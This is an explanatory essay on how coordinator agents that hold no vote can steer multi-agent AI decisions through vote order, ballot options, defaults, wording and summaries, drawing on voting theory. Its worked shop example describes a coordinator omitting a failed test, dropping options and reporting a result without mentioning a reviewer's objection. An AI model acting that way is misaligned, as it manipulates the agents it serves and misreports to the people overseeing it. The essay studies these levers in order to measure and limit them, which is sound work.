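# How Coordinator Agents That Hold No Vote Can Steer Group Decisions

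## What a coordinator without a vote does

Many AI systems now use several agents on one task. An agent is a program built around a language model that can plan, use tools and exchange messages with other programs. The teams can be large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database. Commonly, one agent, usually called an orchestrator, organizes the others. Anthropic's developer guide, *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), recommends starting with this design for most uses.

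A *coordinator* is an agent that organizes a group decision but has no vote in it. It may divide the work, draft the options, ask the questions, summarize the discussion and report the result. The *voters* are the agents or people whose choices count. *Steering* is any change the coordinator causes in the group's decision, on purpose or by accident.

### From request to report

Suppose an online shop learns of a security hole in the software library behind its one-click login. A manager asks an agent system what to do. The coordinator splits the question among four worker agents, collects their findings, and drafts three options. It then puts the options to three reviewer agents, who decide by majority vote, and reports the result to the manager. The shop is invented, but real systems contain most of the parts described here.

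The coordinator first divides the request. It asks the workers how serious the security hole is, whether a patch exists, what a replacement library would cost and how many customers use the feature. It does not ask whether anyone has already broken in, so no worker looks. The lead agent in *Agents that Matter* (2026) divides the work by writing a plan that gives each worker an objective and a focus. It has no tools for acting on its environment and can only write text. The coordinator in *TRINITY* (2025) also picks which language model to call each turn and whether that model will plan, do the work or check it.

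When the findings come back, the coordinator reads them all, decides whether they suffice, and writes a summary for the reviewers. One worker mentioned that the patch failed a test on older phones, but the coordinator leaves this out of the summary for brevity. In the centralized version of the system in *Agents that Matter*, workers hear only from the lead agent, so a fact it does not pass on reaches no other worker. Anthropic calls the orchestrator an "information bottleneck" and warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs.

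Next the coordinator drafts the ballot, which has three options: patch the library tonight, replace it over the coming weeks, or switch one-click login off until the next release. A worker had also suggested keeping the feature and adding a second login step, but the coordinator treats that as a variant of patching and drops it. It labels the patch a "quick fix". It schedules a vote between patching and replacement first, then a vote between the winner and switching the feature off. It lets the security reviewer speak first and closes the discussion after one round.

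Reviewers may not know that a coordinator is making these choices. In one set-up in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a hidden coordinator edits and redistributes the team's messages, which reach the other agents as notices that "Team policy has been updated". The other agents' instructions describe each of them as an equal team member.

Finally, the coordinator reports to the manager that the reviewers have chosen an option, without mentioning that one of the three objected, or why.

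The only decision put to a vote in this sequence was the choice among three options that the coordinator had already written. What goes to a vote is a design choice. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets out a scheme in which a designer states, for each class of decision, whether one agent has authority over it or a rule such as a vote combines several agents' answers. The classes include who handles which sub-question, whether to accept an intermediate result, and what the final answer is. Two systems with identical communication links can differ completely in how they assign this authority. In the shop's system, the reviewers have formal authority over the final answer, but the coordinator may have some of the real authority, meaning actual influence over that answer.

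The unvoted choices fall into seven groups, or levers.

| Lever | A different choice in the shop's case, and what it could do |
|---|---|
| Order | Hold the vote on switching off first, so that a different option enters last and has to win only once |
| Proposals and defaults | Ask for a yes or no on switching off, with the unpatched login staying live if the answer is no; reviewers who fear the hole may accept an option they would not have picked |
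| Option set | Put the second login step on the ballot, where it might beat everything else |
| Information | Include the failed test on older phones, which could cost the patch a vote |
| Wording | Write "untested emergency patch" in place of "quick fix" |
| Conduct of the discussion | Let the reliability reviewer speak first, or allow another round for objections |
| Reporting upward | Tell the manager about the objection, so that the manager may stop the plan |

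The table lists possibilities. Whether language models respond to each lever, and how strongly, is a question for experiments.

### The vocabulary of voting

Some of the ways a coordinator can steer a decision depend on how the voters' rankings of the options combine. Suppose the product reviewer wants the login to stay up, the reliability reviewer distrusts a rushed patch, and the security reviewer cannot accept weeks of exposure while engineers build a replacement.

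| Reviewer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Patch | Replace | Switch off |
| Reliability | Replace | Switch off | Patch |
| Security | Switch off | Patch | Replace |

Under *majority rule*, the option with more than half the votes wins, so two of the three reviewers are enough to decide a vote. Patching beats replacement two to one (product and security), replacement beats switching off two to one (product and reliability), and switching off beats patching two to one (reliability and security). This is a *majority cycle*, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even though each reviewer's own ranking is consistent.

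A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. The cycle above has none. If the security reviewer moved patching to first place and left the rest of the ranking unchanged, patching would beat both rivals and become the Condorcet winner.

A *sincere voter* picks the option it prefers at each vote without looking ahead. If the first vote is between patching and replacement, sincere reviewers choose patching and then drop it for switching off, the product reviewer's worst result. A *strategic voter* considers how the current vote affects later ones. The product reviewer could vote for replacement in the first round, even though patching is its first choice, because replacement would then defeat switching off.

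The *default* is what happens if the voters reject the proposal. If the only question is whether to patch tonight, and a "no" leaves the hole open, the reliability reviewer may well vote yes even though it ranks that option last of the three.

Cycles are not especially common when the options are few and fixed. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways (six rankings each), and 12 of those combinations produce a cycle, which is one in eighteen if every ranking is equally likely. Real preferences are not random, so this figure is only a point of reference, and it is of little use when someone can keep adding options.

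### Influence over what comes to a vote

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this kind of influence. They complained that scholars of local politics looked for power only in open decisions and so missed its second "face", the ability to keep matters from coming up at all. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) called the practice "nondecision-making", which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values, institutions and procedures. In the shop's case, the possibility that someone had already broken in never came up for a decision.

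Bachrach and Baratz used the word "power" only for cases where two parties want different things and one gives way for fear of a penalty. A coordinator threatens no one, so by their definition it has no power over the reviewers. "Influence" is the better word for what it may have, because they distinguished influence from power by the absence of such a threat.

They also warned against inferring power from results. A president who sends Congress only bills that a majority will like may see them all pass, but this doesn't show power over Congress. Similarly, a coordinator whose recommendations always pass may be steering the reviewers or may be good at guessing what they already want, and its acceptance rate can't show which.

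*Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a later critique in the same journal, argues that the idea of a nondecision is confused because it combines covert control with general bias in the system that keeps a matter from being considered. The objection has some force for AI coordinators, since voters can't tell from the ballot whether the coordinator suppressed a missing option or a length limit cut it.

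William Riker studied people who deliberately win by restructuring a choice, which he called *heresthetics*. Riker (1991) contrasted it with rhetoric, which works by persuasion; in heresthetics, "conviction is at best secondary or not involved at all". Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001), in *William Harrison Riker*, credit him as the first political scientist to recognize what game theory could offer the study of politics.

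Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, traced the votes through which the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787 chose a method for electing the president. The delegations, voting by state, adopted election by the national legislature three times over the summer. In July, legislative election beat a rival plan for special electors by seven states to four. On 24 August, John Rutledge of South Carolina, who supported legislative election, moved that the two houses vote in a joint ballot, which would favor the large states. His motion also passed by seven to four. But when opponents proposed electors against this new version, the vote was a tie. The original plan had beaten electors, the joint ballot had beaten the original plan, and electors had tied with the joint ballot. Riker counted this as a cycle despite the tie.

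The delegates saw a deadlock and handed the matter to a committee. Most of its members happened to oppose legislative election. Over a weekend they devised the electoral college, with a concession for nearly every group that might object to legislative election, and the convention approved it by nine states to two. Riker thought that without Rutledge's motion, the cycle would not have existed and legislative election would probably have survived.

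The committee's members had votes in their own state delegations, so the episode separates drafting from voting less cleanly than a coordinator without a vote would. It is still relevant to how often cycles arise. Riker held that when a question allows several standards of judgment, almost certainly no outcome can beat all others, and that the set of possible alternatives is "indefinitely large". A coordinator that can write new options is closer to that situation than to one with three fixed choices, where the odds of a cycle are one in eighteen.

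Only some of the seven levers are heresthetic in Riker's sense. Order, defaults and the option set can change a result without changing any voter's preferences. Summaries and wording change what voters believe about the options, which is closer to rhetoric. A coordinator can do both in one message, and an observer who sees only the final vote cannot tell them apart.

### A test for influence

A coordinator has influence over a decision if replacing it, with the voters and the evidence held fixed, changes the distribution of outcomes.

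The replacement could be another model, the same model with other instructions, or a plain script that lists options in random order. Holding the voters fixed means using the same reviewer agents with the same instructions. Holding the evidence fixed means keeping the material available to the whole system the same, which in the shop's case means the library's code, the security notice and the customer figures. The summary and the workers' findings don't count as evidence here, because the coordinator writes the summary and the findings depend on what it asked. The outcome has to include what the manager finally does, or the test would miss any effect the coordinator has through its report.

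The definition uses a distribution because single runs prove little. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *InconLens* that the same agent with identical inputs may succeed in one run and fail in the next. Suppose the reviewers choose patching in 60 of 100 runs with one coordinator and in 35 of 100 with its replacement. That difference is evidence of influence and gives an estimate of its size. A different outcome in a single run of each would not be evidence of influence.

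A coordinator can also have almost no influence, even when it is free to say anything. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) includes a trial in which a coordinator read a team's answers each round, wrote whatever guidance it liked to each agent and decided when to stop. With the model gpt-oss-120b, the first-round majority was already reliable, and adding the coordinator changed accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points from that first vote, a difference that was not statistically significant. The coordinator found that the agents agreed and stopped almost at once. This result compares having a coordinator with having none, and accuracy is a coarser measure than the full distribution of answers.

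The test can miss influence that coordinators have in common. If two coordinators both always list the cheapest option first, swapping one for the other changes nothing, even if that habit decides every vote. A null result therefore applies only to the replacements that someone has tried. A positive result shows influence, but not necessarily harm. A coordinator that restored the failed phone test to the summary would also have influence, of a kind the shop would welcome.

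The definition does not require the coordinator to want a particular outcome. Its influence can come from a word limit, a habit picked up in training, or ordinary program code. In *Agents that Matter*, when the lead agent's plan is malformed, the software substitutes a generic one, so no agent chose the resulting division of labor. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, to train an orchestrator to decide which agents to call and in what order. Such a system can develop consistent preferences about which agents to consult without aiming for a particular decision. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the broader possibility that harmless quirks in individual agents could add up to outcomes nobody wanted.

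People also steer group decisions by accident. Rutledge favored legislative election, but his motion probably led to its defeat. Showing that a coordinator steers on purpose requires different evidence, such as evidence that it keeps pushing toward the same option by new means after losing control over the order of votes.

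## Choosing the order in which options are voted on

The order of votes can decide a result even when the voters know all the facts and nobody tries to change their minds. Research on this goes back to the 1940s and mostly concerns committees and legislatures. Much of it is mathematical, and it describes what a coordinator could do with an agenda, which is the list of questions and the order in which voters face them. We can't learn from theorems whether language models look for such agendas or find them by accident.

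### A four-option example

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example in which three voters choose among four options and the agenda setter, much like a coordinator, has no vote.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |

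Suppose the default is z, and the coordinator prefers w, then x, then y, with z last. The coordinator uses the *amendment procedure*, in which voters compare each proposal with the current default and the winner becomes the new default. The winner of the last vote takes effect. If the voters vote sincerely, the coordinator can get w by proposing y, then x, then w.

| Vote | For the proposal | Against | New default |
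|---|---|---|---|
| y against z | Voters 2 and 3 | Voter 1 | y |
| x against y | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | x |
| w against x | Voters 1 and 3 | Voter 2 | w |

The group started with z and ended with w, although all three voters prefer z. The minutes would record three ordinary majority votes, but none between w and z. A fourth vote between those two would restore z unanimously, so the coordinator also needs to control when the voting stops.

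A coordinator can produce this result without planning to. A script that listed the proposals in reverse alphabetical order would lead to the same three votes and the same result.

### How far a chain of votes can reach

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that such chains can lead from one option to almost any other. He treated options as points in a space, where one dimension in the shop's case might be the money spent on a fix and another the number of days the login stays off. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. With one dimension and an odd number of voters, the middle voter's ideal point beats every other point, but with two or more dimensions, an unbeatable point almost never exists. McKelvey showed that without one, a chain of majority votes connects any two points.

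*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result well beyond distance-based preferences. It requires only that voters' preferences be continuous and that no two voters have the same preferences, even locally. McKelvey also noted that a series of two-way votes can reach options that every voter likes less than some alternative, as happened with w. Norman Schofield had proved a version for smooth preferences in 1978, and gave conditions under which the group can move along a continuous path of small changes, each winning a majority. Jeffrey Banks later corrected some of Schofield's proofs.

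Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, use mirror images to explain how a series of majority votes can move a policy far from where it started. For example, three voters have ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from the center, and the policy starts at the center. If the policy is reflected across the line through two of the ideal points, its mirror image is exactly as far from both as the original. A point just short of the mirror image is closer to both, so those two voters choose it and outvote the third. Each later vote repeats this step with a different pair. The first four votes can move the policy to just under 2, 3.5, 5.3 and then 6.9 units from the center. By then it is more than three times as far out as any voter's ideal point, and all three voters would rather return to the starting policy.

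Feld and his co-authors give this example's geometry a less alarming reading than the theorem's reputation suggests. They list what the coordinator needs:

- It must know every voter's preferences.
- Voters must act on tiny differences between options.
- Voters must be sincere, or must see only one proposal at a time.
- The default must enter the voting at the start and not at the end.
- There must be no limit on how many proposals the coordinator makes or how much they differ.

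Some of these conditions may be easier to meet with software than with people. A coordinator might be able to read the reviewers' instructions, or run copies of the reviewers beforehand to see how they vote. It could also hold forty votes in a few minutes, more than a human committee would sit through.

The voters' preferences also limit what a coordinator can do. A *median line* is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side of it. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Feld and colleagues prove that one vote can move the outcome away from the center of the yolk by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the yolk is small, a coordinator needs a long agenda to reach an extreme result, with proposals that jump back and forth across the space. Moving toward the center never takes more than two votes.

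A rule that each proposal must stay close to the current default makes extreme results even harder to reach. In one numerical example, the yolk has a radius of 1 and a proposal can differ from the default by at most 6 units. When the default is 2 units from the center, the rule makes no difference. At 10 units, it cuts the largest possible outward step to less than a third of what it would otherwise be, and at 30 units, to a tenth.

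They expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters, but they have not proved it. Examples with three voters, including the triangle and the shop's panel, therefore overstate the danger for a large and varied electorate. Many agent systems have small panels, however, so the three-voter case is realistic for them.

### Grouping options into questions

The order of votes doesn't change which option wins if voters are sincere, a Condorcet winner is on the agenda, and every vote is between two single options. A Condorcet winner beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, so it wins the first vote it enters and every later one.

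But a coordinator can also ask about groups of options. Suppose the shop's three reviewers have the same preferences as before, except that the reliability reviewer now prefers patching to switching the login off.

| Reviewer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Patch | Replace | Switch off |
| Reliability | Replace | Patch | Switch off |
| Security | Switch off | Patch | Replace |

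Patching beats each of the other options by two votes to one, and replacement beats switching off, so the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose the coordinator wants replacement and asks, "Shall we patch tonight, or do something more lasting?" If the group chooses "something more lasting", it then votes between replacement and switching off. The security reviewer has no obvious answer to the first question, because the "lasting" group contains both its favorite option and the one it most wants to avoid.

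Plott and Levine's *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) treats an agenda as a series of votes. Each vote divides the remaining options into two sets, and the group keeps one of them. This repeats until a single option is left. Voters may pick the set that contains their favorite option, avoid the set that contains their least favorite, or compare the average value of the options in each set.

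For the shop, the first two rules give these results:

| First question | If reviewers seek their favorite | If reviewers avoid their worst option |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, or something lasting (replace or switch off)? | Replace | Patch |
| Replace, or act tonight (patch or switch off)? | Patch | Replace |
| Switch off, or keep the login on (patch or replace)? | Patch | Patch |

Under either rule, one of the three questions leads to replacement, the coordinator's preferred outcome, even though another option would have won every two-way vote. But the coordinator has to know which rule the reviewers follow, since the wrong question leads to patching. Under the average rule, the result also depends on how strongly each reviewer prefers one option to another. If the gaps between first, second and third choice are equal, two reviewers have no preference between the sets in the first question,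 and a slight change in the strength of their preferences could change the result.

The rule an AI reviewer follows might depend partly on its instructions. Telling a reviewer to rule out the riskiest course is close to telling it to avoid its worst option. A coordinator that reads or writes the reviewers' prompts would therefore have a good idea of which question to ask.

Plott and Levine came to the subject through a decision at their large flying club, which was to meet once and choose the size and makeup of its aircraft fleet by majority vote. Earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, and the club chose the kind of fleet they favored.

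The case is suggestive but weak evidence. It involved a single decision, and nobody can know what the same members would have chosen under another agenda. The authors were also members of the club, so the agenda's effect is hard to separate from that of their votes and whatever they said to other members. A case in which the coordinator had no vote would be a cleaner test.

Plott and Levine also ran laboratory experiments, which avoid most of these problems. The experimenters paid participants according to the option the group chose, so they knew each person's ranking beforehand, and they had no stake in the result. Plott and Levine concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know how wide that range is or exactly what the influence depends on.

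### Voters who look ahead

The four-option example assumes that voters take each vote at face value. Suppose instead that they are strategic, know one another's rankings and know in advance that the agenda is y, then x, then w. They can reason backward from the last vote, where w would defeat x but lose to either y or z. Passing x in the second vote would therefore lead to w. If y is the default at that point, voters 2 and 3 will reject x to keep y. If z is still the default, all three will reject x to keep z. Since x fails either way, the first vote is effectively a choice between y and z, and y wins. The coordinator ends up with y, its third choice, instead of the w it would get from sincere voters.

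The coordinator can do better by proposing x first and y second. If x passes, it will go on to beat y. If x fails, y will beat z. The first vote is nominally between x and z, but it effectively decides between x and y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so x passes. Voter 1 votes against its favorite, z, because z would go on to lose to y, voter 1's last choice.

The coordinator can't get w with any agenda of this type, because z covers w. Theorists say that one option *covers* another if a majority prefers the first to the second and every option that beats the first also beats the second. A majority prefers z to w, and y, the only option that beats z, also beats w. But z doesn't cover x, because y beats z and loses to x.

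Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that if the coordinator must fix the whole agenda in advance and voters are strategic, the coordinator can obtain only options that the default does not cover. To get past the default, an option must either beat it directly or have a stepping stone, a third option that beats the default and loses to the option the coordinator wants. Option x has y as its stepping stone, but w has none. An earlier conference version, Shepsle and Weingast (1981), *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, concluded that majority preferences alone are a poor guide to what a group will choose, because the rules for building the agenda also constrain the result. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, worked out which options can win under the amendment procedure and found that some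 uncovered options may be unable to win.

Strategic voting protects the group from ending up with an option that everyone likes less than the default, as long as the group holds a fixed series of two-way votes that starts from the default. If every voter ranks an option below the default, then any majority that prefers something else to the default also prefers it to that option. The default therefore covers that option, so the option can't win.

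Beyond that, the protection can be weak. In the shop's original cycle, no option covers another, so the coordinator can still get any of the three chosen by using a different order. Sincere reviewers end up with whichever option enters last, while strategic reviewers end up with the option that beats it. For example, if switching off comes last, strategic reviewers foresee that it would defeat patching but lose to replacement, so they choose replacement in the first vote.

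A change in procedure can limit the coordinator more than strategic voting does. Feld and his co-authors note that parliaments in the English-speaking tradition normally put the default to the vote last. Under the amendment procedure, the final vote is then between the default and one surviving option, so no other option can win unless a majority prefers it to the default. In the four-option example, only y meets that condition, so the coordinator can no longer get w or x chosen, whether voters are sincere or strategic.

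Strategic voters also need to know a good deal about one another. *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* (1988) shows that when they don't, a Condorcet winner can lose even if nearly everyone on the committee ranks it first, and a non-binding straw poll can change the final result. The shop's reviewers probably lack this knowledge, since each sees the coordinator's summary but not the other reviewers' rankings. A coordinator that decides whether to hold a straw poll and whether to share its result would have another way to steer the decision.

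The limit to uncovered options also assumes that the coordinator commits to its agenda before the first vote. A coordinator that writes each proposal after seeing the previous result can often get an outcome it prefers, as the next section explains.

### Agendas of other forms

Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, objected that the reassuring results all assume the amendment procedure. Real agendas, including many in the US Congress, often take other forms. When they included every type of agenda in common parliamentary use, they found that the agenda had more influence, even over strategic voters.

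The simplest alternative is the *successive procedure*, in which the group considers one option at a time and adopts the first that wins a majority. In the four-option example, the coordinator could put w to a vote first, then x, then y, with z staying if the group rejects all three. Strategic voters again reason backward. In the last vote, y would beat z, so voters 1 and 2 would adopt x in the second vote to avoid y. Rejecting w therefore leads to x, and because voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, they adopt w in the first vote.

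All three voters prefer z to w, but they accept w because rejecting it wouldn't lead to z. They have looked ahead correctly, and the coordinator announced every question in advance. The same agenda would fail with sincere voters who look for their favorite. Since w is nobody's favorite, they would reject it, then reject x, and end with y.

In *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, Horan (2021) describes how the two procedures differ in general. Under the successive procedure, strategic voters can end up choosing any option in the *top cycle*, the smallest group of options whose members all beat everything outside it. In the four-option example, the top cycle contains all four. Under the amendment procedure, strategic voters can end up choosing only some of the uncovered options.

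For a three-way cycle like the shop's, the results fit in a short table.

| Procedure | Voters | Winner in a three-way cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Two options at a time | Sincere | The option that enters last |
| Two options at a time | Strategic | The option that beats the last one |
| One option at a time | Strategic | The option the group considers first |

Researchers disagree about how often real legislatures depart from these two procedures. Horan sides with Ordeshook and Schwartz, citing several surveys and case studies that support them. An opposing study found the two standard procedures dominant, but it did not look closely at how votes were held. One of Horan's examples is a mixed procedure that Congress uses when two amendments to a bill conflict. Members vote on the first amendment, then on the second only if the first fails, and finally choose between the resulting bill and existing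 law. A coordinator for AI agents has even more freedom because it may have no parliamentary rules to follow.

Some legislatures limit this freedom by fixing the order in their rules. The Swiss parliament votes first between the proposals that differ least in content and ends with those that differ most, although someone still has to judge which proposals are similar. Such rules take the choice away from the chair, but they don't make the order neutral. Horan notes that no agenda of yes-or-no majority votes can treat all options alike when there are more than two. With strategic voters, the amendment procedure always puts at least one option at a disadvantage, so that it wins only if it is a Condorcet winner, and the successive procedure puts two at this disadvantage. Drawing the order at random would stop the coordinator from choosing which options are disadvantaged, but every draw would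 still disadvantage some option. Ranked ballots, which a later section discusses, avoid voting in sequence.

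## Making proposals one at a time against a default

A coordinator that announces its whole agenda in advance lets strategic voters plan their votes around it. Many coordinators will instead make one proposal, see how the vote goes, and then write the next. In the simplest version, the coordinator makes only one proposal.

### One offer, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies officials who draft a budget and put it to a yes-or-no referendum. The officials want to spend as much as they can. Voters can't amend the proposal, and if they reject it, spending falls back to a default set by law.

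Suppose the shop's coordinator asks the three reviewers to approve a number of engineering hours for securing the login. The reviewers' ideal figures are 30, 50 and 70 hours, and each prefers whichever figure is closer to their own ideal. If they reject the proposal, the team gets 20 hours. The coordinator would like 90.

The middle reviewer decides the vote. A proposal of 80 hours is 30 above this reviewer's ideal and the default is 30 below it, so the reviewer is indifferent between them. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. The reviewer who wants 70 hours also votes yes, and the coordinator gets 80. More generally, if the middle voter wants *m*, the default *q* is below *m*, and the coordinator wants an amount *s* above *m*, the result is the smaller of *s* and 2*m* − *q*.

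| Default (hours) | Most that a majority will accept | Result if the coordinator wants 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |

The further the default falls below what the middle reviewer wants, the more the coordinator can get. This doesn't require a majority cycle. Fifty hours is a Condorcet winner and would easily beat 80, but nobody puts it on the ballot. Looking ahead doesn't help the reviewers because there is no later vote, so sincere and strategic voters behave identically.

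The formula holds only if voters dislike overshooting and undershooting equally. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that lowering a default that is already below the median can never reduce what the officials get approved, as long as each voter has a single most-preferred amount and likes others less the further they lie on either side of it. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive the new one that voters will accept, even though in ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one so costly that all of them would have preferred something cheaper.

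Romer and Rosenthal also suggested a test using school districts in Oregon. Each district could levy a certain sum without asking voters, based on its 1916 budget and growing by 6 percent a year, but needed a referendum to levy more. Districts with a small base in 1916 should therefore spend more now, other things being equal, because their voters face a worse fallback. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing the test when they published, but they concluded that forcing every public program back to a budget of zero for review might strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline.

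In the model, the officials have no say over the default. But a coordinator may well write both the proposal and the description of what happens if it fails, so it could pressure voters to accept the proposal by choosing a default they would like even less.

### Final offers made by language models

Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, ran this kind of vote with language models in every role. Three representatives each had instructions to get the most points for their own group. One of them chose a single final offer, and all three voted on it. If the vote failed, each group got a known fallback. The proposer had a vote, so it was not strictly a coordinator.

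In games with GPT-4.1 where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 final offers passed under majority rule, and each of the 15 left one group worse off than the fallback would have. When passing required all three votes, only two of 24 passed, and both made every group better off.

A second set of 60 games used the model Qwen3-Next-80B and required unanimity. The voters behaved as the theory assumes. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative of the losing group voted against all 83 offers that would have reduced its points. But the voters' prompts stated how the offer compared with their fallback, so they had little to work out.

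The proposers were much worse at their job. In one game the fallback was worth 41 points to the proposer and 42 to each of the other two. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, the second representative vetoed it, and the proposer got 41. Another available plan would have given the proposer 57 and still left the other two better off than the fallback. Only six of the 60 games ended with a plan that helped everyone. That number rose to 31 when the proposer could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, but picking plans at random would have put about that many such plans to a vote.

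So a proposer with an explicit goal may still fail to steer because it doesn't count votes. Fuad Ali replayed the GPT-4.1 games with software that displayed how many groups would gain, plus an instruction to assume that voters follow their own interests. The proposer then picked its most profitable passable plan 32 percentage points more often. Nobody voted on the replayed offers. The models were also told to favor their own group, so the games don't show whether a coordinator would do this unprompted.

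Voters can limit a proposer by rejecting offers that are merely better than nothing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or rejects the split, in which case both get nothing. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes several studies in which language models, like people, rejected low offers unless told to maximize their own gain. A reviewer who behaved this way might refuse 80 hours and force the coordinator closer to 50. But the evidence is mixed. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reviews other experiments in which models acted much like the self-interested maximizers of economics textbooks.

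### Several offers before a deadline

Ali and colleagues' main theorem concerns an agenda setter that has no vote and makes a fixed number of proposals, choosing each one after seeing the result of the previous vote. The default that stands after the last vote takes effect. The setter can't commit in advance to future proposals, and the voters are strategic, each voting as though its ballot will decide the matter.

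Three definitions are needed, with the coordinator in the setter's role:

- An option is *improvable* if the coordinator and a majority of voters both prefer some other option to it.
- A decision is *manipulable* if every option except the coordinator's favorite is improvable.
- The *favorite improvement* on an option *p*, written φ(*p*), is whatever the coordinator likes best among *p* itself and the options that a majority prefers to *p*.

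Suppose there are finitely many options and nobody is indifferent between any two. By Theorem 1, if the number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one, the coordinator gets its favorite option from every starting default if and only if the decision is manipulable. With fewer rounds, or when the decision isn't manipulable, the outcome is still easy to find by starting at the default and applying φ once per round.

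In the four-option example from the previous section, the default is z, all three voters prefer z to w, and the coordinator ranks w first, then x, y and z. Only y beats z, so φ(z) = y. Only x beats y, so φ(y) = x. Both w and z beat x, and the coordinator prefers w, so φ(x) = w. Three rounds therefore move the group from z to y, then x, then w. With an agenda fixed in advance, the coordinator could get no better than x from strategic voters.

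Reasoning backward from the last round shows why the voters go along with this. Nothing follows the vote in that round, so a majority will accept the favorite improvement on whatever default remains. A default of z is replaced by y, y by x, and x by w.

One round earlier, if the default is y and the coordinator proposes x, passing x leads to w and keeping y leads to x. So the voters are effectively choosing between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. If the default is still z and the coordinator proposes y, the effective choice is between x and y, and x wins.

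So in the first round, accepting y leads to w and keeping z leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 again choose w. These are the same proposals that work on sincere voters, and they all pass, but with different supporters.

| Vote | In favor if sincere | In favor if strategic |
|---|---|---|
| y against z | Voters 2 and 3 | Voters 1 and 3 |
| x against y | Voters 1 and 2 | Voters 1 and 3 |
| w against x | Voters 1 and 3 | Voters 1 and 3 |

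The strategic votes look odd. Voter 1 supports its last choice, y, over its favorite, z. In the next round, voter 3 supports its last choice, x, over its favorite, y, while voter 2 opposes its own favorite, x. All three would be happier with z, but they can't keep it, because voters 2 and 3 would give it up for y in the last round.

When the coordinator announced the same proposals in advance, strategic voters could save y by rejecting x. A coordinator that writes its proposals as it goes can respond by proposing x again, and this time x would pass.

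The coordinator doesn't need a long-range plan. Ali and colleagues call its strategy "greedy" because in each round it proposes the best option it could get if voting stopped after that round. An agent with a mild, consistent preference would follow the same path if it kept proposing whatever it liked best among the options likely to pass. This path may not be visible in the voting record. In another equilibrium, the coordinator proposes w at once, and voters 1 and 3 accept it because refusing would lead to x. The only recorded vote would then be a two-to-one win for w over z, even though every voter prefers z to w.

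When the coordinator adapts its proposals, the outcome is also the same whether an accepted proposal becomes the new default or ends the discussion. With fixed agendas, the coordinator's power depended on which of these two rules applied.

### When the coordinator gets stuck

Suppose the shop's reviewers are in their original cycle, where patching beats replacement, replacement beats switching off, and switching off beats patching. The default is patching, there are two rounds, and the coordinator wants replacement. The coordinator can get replacement only by proposing switching off first and replacement second.

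The route works if patching is the coordinator's last choice. The coordinator proposes switching off. The reviewers know that if they refuse, it will propose the same thing in the final round and win. So they are choosing between replacement and switching off, and two of the three prefer replacement.

If switching off is the coordinator's last choice, the same proposal fails. If the reviewers refuse it, the coordinator would rather leave patching in place than try again. The reviewers can see this, so they refuse, and patching stays in place. Patching is unimprovable, meaning that the coordinator has no believable threat.

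A coordinator that could commit to a fixed agenda would avoid this problem. It would announce a vote on replacement followed by a vote on switching off, with no changes allowed. Rejecting replacement would then lead to switching off, so the reviewers would accept replacement. Ali and colleagues give a similar case in which a setter does better by fixing the agenda in advance than by choosing each proposal as it goes. Human chairs find it hard to commit to making a proposal they don't want, but a script can do it easily, provided the voters know that the script can't change.

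A Condorcet winner also blocks the coordinator, unless it is the coordinator's favorite, because no majority will leave it for another option. But this protects the group only if the Condorcet winner is the default or is adopted during the voting. In the version of the shop's case where patching beats both rivals, a coordinator that wants replacement can't get it adopted if patching is the default. If the default is switching off, the coordinator can get replacement adopted by proposing it and never mentioning patching.

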